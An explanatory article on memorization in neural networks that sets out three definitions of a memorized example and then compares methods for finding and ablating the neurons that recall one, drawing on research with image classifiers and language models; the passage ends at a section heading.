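# Locating and Deleting Individual Memorized Training Examples in Neural Networks

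## What it means to locate a memorized training example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as labeled photographs or a large body of text. Most of what the network learns also applies to inputs outside the collection, which is why it can label a new photograph or write a new sentence. But some of what it learns applies only to single examples. An image classifier may answer "frog" for one photograph of a truck because that photograph was labeled "frog" during training, and a language model may complete the opening of an email signature with the correct telephone number. A training example is memorized if the network reproduces its label or content only because that example was in the training data.

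Localization is the search for a small set of neurons or weights responsible for one behavior of a network, in this case the recall of one memorized training example. If such a set exists, switching it off might delete the example without changing the network's other behavior.

One reason to locate and delete memorized examples is privacy. Language models can reproduce telephone numbers and other personal details from their training text, and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training set. Another reason is copyright. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the text of *The Da Vinci Code*, and notes that litigants now often cite research on memorization.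 With classifiers, the aim is more often to undo the effects of bad training data. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) mentions items that are outdated, mislabeled or poisoned (tampered with or planted by an attacker). Training a new network without the unwanted items would certainly remove their influence, but this is too expensive for a large network. Researchers therefore study unlearning, which means changing the trained network so that it behaves as if those items had never been in its training set. They also want to understand how one set of weights can hold both general rules and isolated exceptions.

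### Three definitions of memorization

The most exact definition compares training with an item to training without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, state it for classifiers as a difference of two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on item i after training on all the data] − Pr[correct on item i after training on all the data except i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. Suppose a network labels a blurred picture of an otter correctly with probability 0.98 when the picture was in its training set and 0.12 when it was not. The picture's memorization score is then 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. A clear picture of a cat might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because the network can learn to label it from the other cat pictures in the training set.

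Computing this leave-one-out score directly is impractical for most purposes. Feldman and Zhang estimated that scoring a set of 50,000 items with reasonable precision would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared, for every item, the networks trained on it with those trained without it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the items scored 0.3 or more. These were a mix of atypical pictures, outliers and labeling mistakes. Removing all of them from the training data lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for removing a random set of the same size, so at least some memorization is useful to the network.

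Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They replaced the chance of a correct label with the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly. For each dataset, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. An unusual press notice in capital letters scored 0.65. A templated news item about stock options scored 0.04 because the training data contained many near-copies, so removing one changes almost nothing.

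A test that takes less computation uses deliberately wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that image networks can fit completely random labels perfectly, with the same training settings as for true ones. Nothing in the picture or the rest of the data points to a random wrong label, so a network that reproduces it must have memorized it. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in several image collections to a random incorrect class. A network that had never seen one of these items would seldom choose its particular wrong label, so the second term of the leave-one-out score is small and a single trained network is enough to find the memorized items. The test misses memorized examples with correct labels, such as the blurred otter, so Maini and colleagues repeated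 part of their work on atypical pictures with true labels.

Memorization in language models usually means verbatim memorization, in which a model given the opening of a training text reproduces the continuation word for word, or nearly so. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable with k tokens of context if a k-token passage precedes it in the training data and the model, prompted with that passage, outputs the string when it picks the most probable token at each step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

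Such a match may not show memorization, because a capable model may complete a text it never saw if the continuation is easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving the model OLMo 2 32B passages from Wikipedia entries dated before and after the end of its training data. With continuations of 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorized. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of memorization. Even among longer training texts, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found a significant share that the model could largely infer from the opening, and they argue for studying these separately from texts that it recalls.

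Conversely, a model can store a text in its weights without ever outputting it in practice. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized when the model gives it a higher probability than it gives any comparable passage outside the training data, and for some books that threshold is as low as 10⁻²⁷. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

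The three definitions do not pick out the same examples. A software license that appears a thousand times in the training data is easy to extract word for word, yet its leave-one-out score is close to zero. For the same reason, a result about where wrong labels are located in an image classifier may not apply to passages of text, so it matters which kind of example each experiment used.

### Neurons and ablation

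A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a hidden layer (one between the input and output), the unit that produces each number is called a neuron, and the number is its activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights, which set how strongly each number counts in the next calculation, stay fixed after training. Convolutional networks, often used for images, slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. Studies of memorization generally treat each channel as one neuron.

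Ablating a neuron means setting its output to zero and observing what changes. Papers also call this dropout at test time, deactivation or knockout. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a zero activation has no special meaning to the network, and considers the neuron's average value over a dataset slightly more principled. It also warns that ablation tends to put a network into states unlike any it normally enters, so some of the damage may come from the unusual state itself.

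In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it is possible to write down exactly what ablation takes away. Transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own. The state at a position is a vector x, a long list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of a feed-forward layer with n neurons as a sum:

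FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i for the input x, and vᵢ is its output vector, a fixed row of weights. Ablating neuron 2 sets a₂ to zero, which removes the term a₂v₂ and leaves every other term unchanged for the same x. Later layers receive a changed input and may respond to it. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum for the gated feed-forward layers of newer models, where the activation includes an extra factor, the gate, and can be negative.

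Each term pushes the model toward some words and away from others. If e is the vector the model uses for a given word, the term aᵢvᵢ adds aᵢ(vᵢ · e) to that word's score, which raises or lowers the word's probability relative to other words. Geva and colleagues inspected the words that individual output vectors favor most. One vector in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, favored "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Suppose the neuron with this vector helps the model recall a memorized paragraph about a café. Ablating it would weaken the recall, but would also remove the push toward these words in every other text about drinks where the neuron is active. Hakimi and colleagues object to ablation because it removes a neuron's contribution to everything the neuron takes part in.

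### What "localized" can mean

A report that someone has localized a memorized example may make any of four claims:

- The neurons matter to the example: without them, recall fails.
- They suffice for it: putting their activations in place is enough to produce the recall.
- They serve nothing else: ablating them leaves other memorized examples and general ability intact.
- Removing them removes the information: the example does not come back by some other route.

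An invented example shows how much these differ. A network has memorized two texts, A and B, and recalls a text whenever the score of its correct next word is at least 4. Each score is the sum of contributions from three neurons. A gets 2 from neuron 1 and 3 from neuron 2, and B gets 3 from neuron 2 and 2 from neuron 3.

| Ablated | Score of A | Score of B | Still recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | A and B |
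| neuron 1 | 3 | 5 | B |
| neuron 2 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| neuron 3 | 5 | 3 | A |

Somebody who wants to delete A and looks for the neuron with the largest effect on it will choose neuron 2. Ablating neuron 2 lowers A's score by 3 points but also destroys B. Ablating neuron 1 lowers A's score by only 2 points, which is still enough to destroy A, and leaves B untouched. A neuron's importance to A is therefore different from its specificity, the degree to which ablating it harms the target and nothing else. Measuring specificity requires measuring the effect on B too, so ranking neurons by their importance to A alone gives no basis for choosing neuron 1, however careful the measurements are.

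Researchers test sufficiency with activation patching, in which they record activations from a run where the network gives the answer and copy some of them into a run where it does not. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. In the table, neurons 1 and 2 are each necessary for A, but neither reaches the threshold of 4 by itself. If the threshold for recall were 2, either neuron alone would be enough for A, and no single ablation could erase it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealized model that redundancy produces this pattern, in which patching any one component flips the decision and ablating any one has no effect. Something similar happens in real transformers, where Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over part of a task when researchers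 disable the component that normally does it. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. A neuron that appears dispensable under ablation may therefore contribute substantially to the network's answer.

The fourth claim is the hardest to establish. After the ablation of neuron 1, text A still gets 3 points from neuron 2. A different prompt that raised neuron 2's activation by a third would bring the score back to 4, and the model would produce A again. Recall does depend on the prompt. In a test set weighted toward repeated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of the sequences from a 6-billion-weight model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. Hakimi and colleagues therefore claim only that their method suppresses a given continuation after a given opening, not that it removes the underlying information.

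Torkzadehmahani and colleagues set a stricter standard for classifiers. On the items to be forgotten, the altered network should give the same distribution of outputs as a network trained from scratch without them. Removing the memorized label is not enough to meet this standard. If the network classifies the truck labeled "frog" as a "ship" after an ablation, it no longer gives the memorized label, but a network that had never seen the picture would probably have answered "truck".

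Most experiments in this field ablate part of the network and observe that recall fails. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such evidence supports conclusions about how that ablation affects the tested prompts, but does not yet show that the location is unique. By that standard, an ablation supports only the first of the four claims.

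### Three views of where memorized examples are

The first view is that a few neurons hold each memorized example and do little else, like neuron 1 in the table. Maini and colleagues reached this view with image classifiers, and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) defends a similar one for image generators, with small groups of attention units in place of single neurons. The second view, which Dentan and colleagues endorse for text, is that the network recalls memorized examples using neurons that also do general work, so most of them resemble neuron 2 and there is no separate store to remove. The third view is that the location depends on the training method, so a suitable method can confine memorized examples to neurons chosen in advance.

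## How search methods rank neurons for one memorized sequence

Testing any of these views on a language model requires a way to find the neurons that matter to one memorized text. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compared five methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models. Each method gives every feed-forward neuron an attribution score, which estimates its importance to one memorized sequence, and returns the k% of neurons with the highest scores in each layer. Following earlier work, Chang and colleagues assumed that most memorization happens in feed-forward layers, and they left attention layers out of the search. The five methods therefore can't detect any attention units that help to recall the sequence.

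### The memorization loss

Each sequence consists of an opening p, which serves as the prompt, and a true continuation of T tokens, s₁ to s_T. For the Pythia models, the opening has 32 tokens and the continuation 48. The memorization loss is the mean negative log-probability of the continuation:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(sₜ | p, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is conditioned on the true earlier tokens, so one wrong prediction does not affect later terms. Suppose a memorized telephone number has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The loss is then (0.105 + 0.223 + 0.051)/3 = 0.127. It would be zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1. Three of the five methods use this loss directly.

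### Zero-Out and Activations

Zero-Out is a brute-force search. It ablates one neuron, records how much the loss rises, restores the neuron and moves on to the next:

score(i) = L(with aᵢ set to 0) − L

If ablating a neuron lowers the probability of the first token in the telephone number from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.493 and Zero-Out gives the neuron a score of 0.366. The score measures only the causal effect of ablating one neuron at a time. It is also slow to compute. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, so Zero-Out needs more than half a million ablations for each sequence.

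Activations avoids all of this by reading the scores off a single run of the model. The method measures the length of each neuron's term aᵢvᵢ in the feed-forward sum, averaged over the tokens of the continuation:

score(i) = (1/T) · Σₜ |aᵢ(t)| · ‖vᵢ‖

The formula doesn't include the loss or the probability of the correct token, so a neuron scores as high for pushing strongly toward a wrong word as for pushing equally strongly toward the right one. A neuron that is very active on all text also scores high for every sequence.

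### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one quantity changes slightly. Using a neuron's gradient to estimate the effect of ablating it can save compute, but the estimate fails where the output has leveled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

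Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, here x = 0, to the actual value. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the increase in f.

Chang and colleagues apply the method to one layer at a time. Let a be the list of all activations in the layer at one token position, and let P(αa) be the probability of the correct next token when the whole list is multiplied by α. Then

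IGᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

and the neuron's score is the mean of IGᵢ over the tokens of the continuation. In practice, a sum over 20 values of α replaces the integral. Chang and colleagues tried up to 300 values and found no improvement.

The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the probability that the model would lose if the whole layer were set to zero. How the method divides this total among the neurons depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two quantities with identical roles and values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still rests on assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give an example in which the output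 is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on gives each input half. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

Researchers studying memory in language models first applied integrated gradients to facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, an early language model from Google, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each feed-forward neuron for its contribution to the answer "Dublin". For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. Of these, they kept only the neurons that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, because the others might respond to the wording instead. About four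 neurons per fact remained, which they named knowledge neurons. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

Dai and colleagues give a different formula from the one above. They raise a single neuron from zero to its actual value and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral along this path is the probability with the neuron minus the probability without it, so the knowledge-neuron score, as written, is Zero-Out with probability in place of loss. The layer-wide path in the formula above gives different scores when neurons can substitute for one another.

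*Darkness Visible* (2026) concludes that "knowledge neurons" route information, and that their high scores reflect influence on the output rather than storage of the fact. The paper repeats the scoring for 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Several of these neurons were in the top 20 for nearly every prompt, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average.

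This conflicts with what Dai and colleagues found in BERT, where facts of different kinds shared almost no knowledge neurons (0.09 per pair of facts). But Dai and colleagues searched all layers and kept only neurons that recurred across prompts, whereas *Darkness Visible* took a fixed number of neurons from one layer for single prompts. The dispute at least shows that a high score alone doesn't prove that a neuron stores something.

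Chang and colleagues also distinguish facts from memorized sequences. A model can express a fact in many wordings, but it reproduces a memorized sequence as one long string, nearly word for word. A search method therefore can't require a sequence's neurons to recur across wordings, and has to score them using the one prompt that triggers the sequence.

### Learned masks: Slimming and Hard Concrete

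Chang and colleagues adapted the other two methods from pruning, the practice of removing parts of a network to make it smaller. Both methods multiply each neuron's activation by a mask value mᵢ, where 1 leaves the neuron unchanged and 0 ablates it. With the model's weights fixed, training adjusts all the mask values together to keep the memorization loss low while a penalty pushes them toward 0. The mask values should end near 0 except on the neurons needed to recall the sequence, where they should stay well above it.

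Slimming uses an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the mask values:

minimize L(with mask m) + λ · Σᵢ |mᵢ|

The constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the loss. Each mask value starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1, and its final value is the neuron's score.

The L1 penalty turns down even the neurons that recall needs, as far as the loss allows, because lowering a mask value from 1 to 0.4 reduces the penalty by 0.6λ. A neuron may then end at 0.4 because it matters little or because recall still works with less of its output. An L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero mask values, removes this ambiguity because it adds λ for a neuron whether its value is 0.4 or 1. But the count changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and trying every combination of n neurons would take 2ⁿ tests.

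Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, found a way around this by making each mask value random during training. They call the distribution of the values "hard concrete". A neuron no longer has a fixed mask value but a positive parameter m, and each training step computes a new mask value z from it:

1. Draw a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1.
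2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log m)/β), where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1: s′ = 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clip it: z is 0 if s′ is negative, 1 if s′ is above 1, and otherwise s′.

If m = 1 and β = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.012 and s′ = −0.085, so z = 0 and the neuron is off for this step. A draw of 0.6 gives z = 0.73, and a draw of 0.9 gives z = 1. Without the stretching, s would approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. Raising m makes the neuron more likely to be on. With log m = 3, z is exactly 1 in about 86% of draws.

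The temperature β controls how close the mask is to an on/off switch. With m = 1, z lies strictly between 0 and 1 in 54% of draws at β = 0.5 and in 12% at β = 0.1. At β = 0, every draw would be exactly 0 or 1, and the method would lose its gradients.

Gradients can reach m because the random draw u does not depend on it. Once u is fixed, z is an ordinary function of m, and wherever s′ lies between 0 and 1, a small change in m slightly changes z and the loss. When s′ is clipped, m gets no gradient from the loss. But training keeps drawing new values of u, and some of them put s′ between 0 and 1, so on average the mask value responds smoothly to m.

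The penalty is smooth too. Instead of counting the neurons that happen to be on, it adds up each neuron's probability of having a nonzero mask value:

minimize L(with random mask z) + λ · Σᵢ σ(log mᵢ − β · log(0.1/1.1))

With m = 1 and β = 0.5, a neuron contributes 0.77 to the sum. After training the masks, Chang and colleagues use σ(log mᵢ) as each neuron's score. Louizos and colleagues had trained the masks together with the network's weights to build smaller networks. Chang and colleagues keep the weights fixed and use the same procedure to search for neurons involved in the memorized sequence.

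Both kinds of mask are trained only on the target sequence. If the model needs a neuron for every English sentence, it also needs that neuron for a memorized one, and neither formula excludes it. The other three methods can also select such neurons, because none of them accounts for the effect on other text.

### Costs and the choice of neurons in each layer

Chang and colleagues timed the five methods on one sequence that the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model had memorized, using a single graphics processor:

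| Method | What it requires | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | one run of the model | 0.3 seconds |
| Slimming | training one mask value per neuron | 12 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | training one random mask value per neuron | 1 minute |
| Integrated gradients | gradients at 20 points for each layer and token | 43 minutes |
| Zero-Out | one ablation per neuron | 8.5 hours |

Zero-Out would have taken about 177 days to process the 500 test sequences at 8.5 hours each, so Chang and colleagues left it out of the tests on this model. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers usually apply gradient and ablation methods to whole hidden states because applying them to single neurons takes too much computation. Methods that need only one run take little compute, but many studies have challenged their validity. Learned masks avoid most of this computation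 because one training run scores all neurons together. However, both mask methods were sensitive to settings such as λ and the learning rate, which Chang and colleagues had to tune on five sequences for each model.

After scoring every neuron, Chang and colleagues select the top k% within each layer rather than across the whole network. All the methods gave larger scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so a network-wide ranking selected hardly any from the upper layers. In their test with known locations, ranking within layers found more of the right neurons overall.

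An ablation experiment also favors choosing neurons from many layers. In GPT-2 XL, the top 0.1% of neurons in each layer except the lowest comes to about 300 neurons. Ablating these weakened recall of the target far more than ablating the 300 highest-scoring neurons of any single layer except the first, where ablation also badly damaged recall of other memorized sequences. With Zero-Out and Activations scores, ablating even five times as many neurons from one layer weakened recall less than ablating the set drawn from many layers, again except near the bottom. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model stores a memorized sequence across many layers, with a few important neurons in each. However, a fixed quota per layer selects neurons even from a layer that contributes nothing to the sequence.

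### When two neurons can each do the job

All these scores can mislead when a network has more than one way to recall an item. Suppose it recalls an item if either neuron A or neuron B is active, and both normally are. Let the loss be 0 when recall succeeds and 5 when it fails, and let an L0 penalty charge 1 for each neuron that the mask keeps:

| Neurons kept | Item recalled? | Loss | Penalty | Total |
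|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A only | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | no | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Zero-Out compares the first row with the second and third. The loss is 0 in all three, so A and B both score zero, the same as a neuron that does nothing. The L0 mask minimizes the total by keeping one neuron and dropping the other. If it keeps A, then A gets a high score and B a low one. But ablating only A gives the third row, where B is active and the network still recalls the item, so deleting the item requires ablating both neurons.

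When either of two neurons is enough for full recall, some of the other methods give both a score of zero. Suppose neurons A and B have activations a = b = 1, and the strength of recall is a + b, capped at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) analyzes a small network of this kind and shows that zeroing either input changes nothing and that the plain gradient is also zero. Integrated gradients along the layer-wide path scales a and b together, so recall grows until a = b = 0.5, and each neuron scores 0.5. The single-neuron path of Dai and colleagues gives both neurons zero, because the other neuron stays at 1 and already holds recall at its maximum. The layer-wide path also gives both zero if A and B are in different layers and B does not depend on A, because it scales only one layer at a time.

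If the two neurons are exactly equal, Slimming lowers both mask values together from 1 to 0.5, where any further drop would weaken recall. But if A contributes slightly more, say 1.1 per unit of activation compared with 1 for B, the mask with the lowest penalty keeps A at 0.91 and drops B entirely.

The example shows a general mismatch between mask learning, which searches for a small set of neurons sufficient for recall, and deletion, which requires a set that recall cannot do without. If additional neurons never hinder recall, ablating a set erases the item only when the set includes at least one neuron from every group sufficient for recall. Any group left intact can still produce the item. Deletion therefore requires ablating both A and B if either is enough for recall, but only one of them if the network needs both. In the second case, a mask would keep both, so ablating everything it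 keeps would do more damage than necessary.

Activation patching also identifies different components depending on its direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that copying activations from a successful run into a failed one identifies sufficient components, even if redundancy makes them unnecessary, while copying from a failed run into a successful one identifies necessary components.

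*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence of such redundancy in real models, at least for facts. It describes sets of knowledge neurons in two multilingual models where suppressing part of a set barely changes the probability of the right answer, but suppressing the whole set lowers it sharply. Chen and colleagues call these neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. They avoid the word "redundant" because each neuron may also help store other facts, which deleting it would harm. Checking every subset of 20 neurons would take about a million tests, so they searched only the 190 possible pairs.

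A second study, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), looked at larger groups. It clustered neurons by the strength of their connections and searched for several clusters that could each express the same fact alone. In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's clusters lowered the probability of the answer by about 9% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by about 56%. The procedure kept only clusters that could express the fact alone, so these figures show that redundant groups exist but not how common they are. Neither study examined text that a model reproduces word for word.

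Despite the mismatch, the learned masks found the right neurons most often in Chang and colleagues' comparison and were the best at erasing the target. Chang and colleagues believe this is because learning a mask evaluates many neurons jointly, while the other methods score each neuron separately. Integrated gradients is a partial exception, because its path scales a whole layer. The results for Zero-Out fit this explanation. It directly measures the effect of ablating each neuron alone, but the neurons it selected were not the best ones to ablate together. Chang and colleagues did not test the explanation separately from the other differences between the methods.

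A mask can succeed where Zero-Out fails. In a variation on the example, three neurons each contribute 2 points to an item, and recall needs 4. Removing any one neuron leaves 4 points, so the network still recalls the item, and ablating neurons one at a time identifies none of them. A mask with an L0 penalty keeps two neurons, the fewest that suffice. Ablating those two leaves only 2 points, which erases the item. A mask therefore fails as a guide to deletion only when the neurons it leaves out are enough to recall the item by themselves.

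## First view: a few neurons hold each memorized example

If the first view is right, switching off a few neurons will make a network lose one memorized example and almost nothing else. The best evidence comes from image models rather than text models. Maini and colleagues searched image classifiers for the neurons responsible for memorizing individual wrong labels, and Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched an image generator for those responsible for copying individual training pictures. Earlier research on where networks memorize had mostly compared whole layers and usually located memorization in the last few.

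### The belief that the last layers memorize

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how many layers a network needs before its answer for an image stops changing. After each layer, they compared the image's activations with those of the training images and took the most common label among the 30 most similar. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. Images with a depth of zero, for which comparing raw pixels already gives the final answer, were typical members of their class. Those with the greatest depths were mislabeled or visually confusing. In networks trained with 40% random labels, the training images most similar to a mislabeled image tended to have its true label in earlier layers, and its assigned label only in later layers.

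Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues reached a similar result with a geometric measure in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021). They shuffled some of the labels, trained networks to fit nearly the whole training set, and computed the manifold capacity of each layer. This is roughly the number of classes that flat boundaries can separate, divided by the number of dimensions of the activations. When they grouped the mislabeled images by their wrong labels, the capacity stayed low through most of the network and rose abruptly in the last layers. In the early layers, the same images still clustered by their true labels.

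Stephenson and colleagues then tried to undo the memorization by resetting the weights of a single layer to their values at an earlier point in training, leaving the other layers unchanged. Resetting the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, brought accuracy on new images to more than 90% of its peak during training.

The votes and the capacities show where a wrong label becomes readable, which may not be where the network stores it. If the label "frog" first becomes readable in layer 14, each of the 13 earlier layers may have made a small change that contributed to it. The rewinding experiment is better evidence because it changes the network, but Stephenson and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on new images, not whether the network still gave the wrong labels.

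### Three tests of single layers

Maini and colleagues tested this belief on mislabeled examples. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer on image datasets in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers).

Their first test, gradient accounting, asks which layers the mislabeled items change most during training. Each training step moves the weights along the gradient of the loss, so they computed the size of the gradient separately for the clean and the mislabeled items:

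‖∂L(clean)/∂θₗ‖ and ‖∂L(mislabeled)/∂θₗ‖

θₗ stands for the weights of layer l, and dividing by the square root of their number makes large and small layers comparable. No layer stood out, whereas the second quantity should dominate in the last layers if they did the memorizing. In every layer, the mislabeled 10% contributed about as much as the clean 90%, or roughly nine times as much per item. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites, stayed below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

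This test is weaker evidence about location than it seems. Maini and colleagues also observed that the total gradient was much smaller than either of its two parts. Two vectors whose sum is much smaller than either one must have similar lengths and nearly opposite directions, so this pattern will appear in any layer where the parts nearly cancel, whether or not that layer ends up storing wrong labels.

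The second test, layer rewinding, resembles the experiment of Stephenson and colleagues, but Maini and colleagues measured accuracy on the mislabeled items. The network reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until epoch 30 (the thirtieth pass through the training data), so restoring a layer's weights from an earlier epoch should remove any wrong labels it stored. Rewinding most layers that far, including the last ones, had little effect. The layers that mattered varied with the network and the data. In ResNet-50, the third block of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The same layers were important for clean images.

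The two rewinding experiments appear to conflict, but their setups differed. Stephenson and colleagues rewound a VGG-16 network after training it for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, while Maini and colleagues trained other networks on easier data for 50 epochs. Since the critical layers change with the network and the task, the last convolutional layer may well have been critical in that VGG-16. The newer results still contradict the general rule that memorization happens at the end of a network.

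In the third and most informative test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on clean items only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly 100% of the wrong labels at some point during retraining. The reset layer was never trained on those labels, so the other layers must have contained the information. For example, if the earlier layers already place a truck labeled "frog" among the frogs, a last layer that learns to label frogs from clean images will also label the truck "frog".

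A failure in this test is inconclusive, because retraining may reach a different solution that fits the clean items equally well. On MNIST, with the fifth layer reset, accuracy on the mislabeled items rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%. Maini and colleagues repeated the test with atypical images that had correct labels. They could retrain every layer to full accuracy on images left out of retraining, which suggests that this kind of memorization is even more spread out.

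All three tests treat one layer at a time. They show that most single layers are dispensable, but they don't rule out that two late layers each hold enough to replace the other. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) also replaced runs of neighboring layers, using language models trained on 12 text-classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong. They found that memorization builds up gradually across layers and that early layers generally matter more than late ones.

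### Removing neurons until the label flips

Even if memorization involves many layers, it may still use only a few neurons in each. Maini and colleagues looked for such neurons in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 clean images, they removed one neuron after another until the network no longer gave the label it had learned. To choose the next neuron for an image x with label y, they took the one with the largest value of

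∇θ [ loss(x, y) − average loss on a random batch of training images ]

Here ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term favors neurons through which the loss on the chosen image can rise quickly. The second term penalizes neurons whose removal would also raise the loss on other images. None of the five search methods for language models has a term like the second one, which would favor neuron 1 over neuron 2 in the example with texts A and B. The search is greedy: it takes the neuron that looks best at each step and never reconsiders an earlier choice.

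They also averaged the network's predictions over five copies of the image with random noise added. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can often flip a classifier's answer, and because of the same weakness, a gradient-based search might return neurons that matter only for one exact arrangement of pixels. Averaging over noisy copies makes this less likely. Finally, they averaged the number of neurons found for each image over 30 runs of the search.

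Flipping the prediction for a mislabeled image required removing 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than 10. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after removing the neurons for a mislabeled image than after removing those for a clean one. The chosen neurons were scattered over similar sets of layers for both kinds of image.

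A low count also suggests that an image is mislabeled. The count detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabeled image had a lower count than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. Maini and colleagues concluded that a small number of neurons, scattered across the network, are responsible for each memorized example. This led them to devise example-tied dropout, a training method that reserves neurons for memorized examples in advance.

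### Storage or fragility

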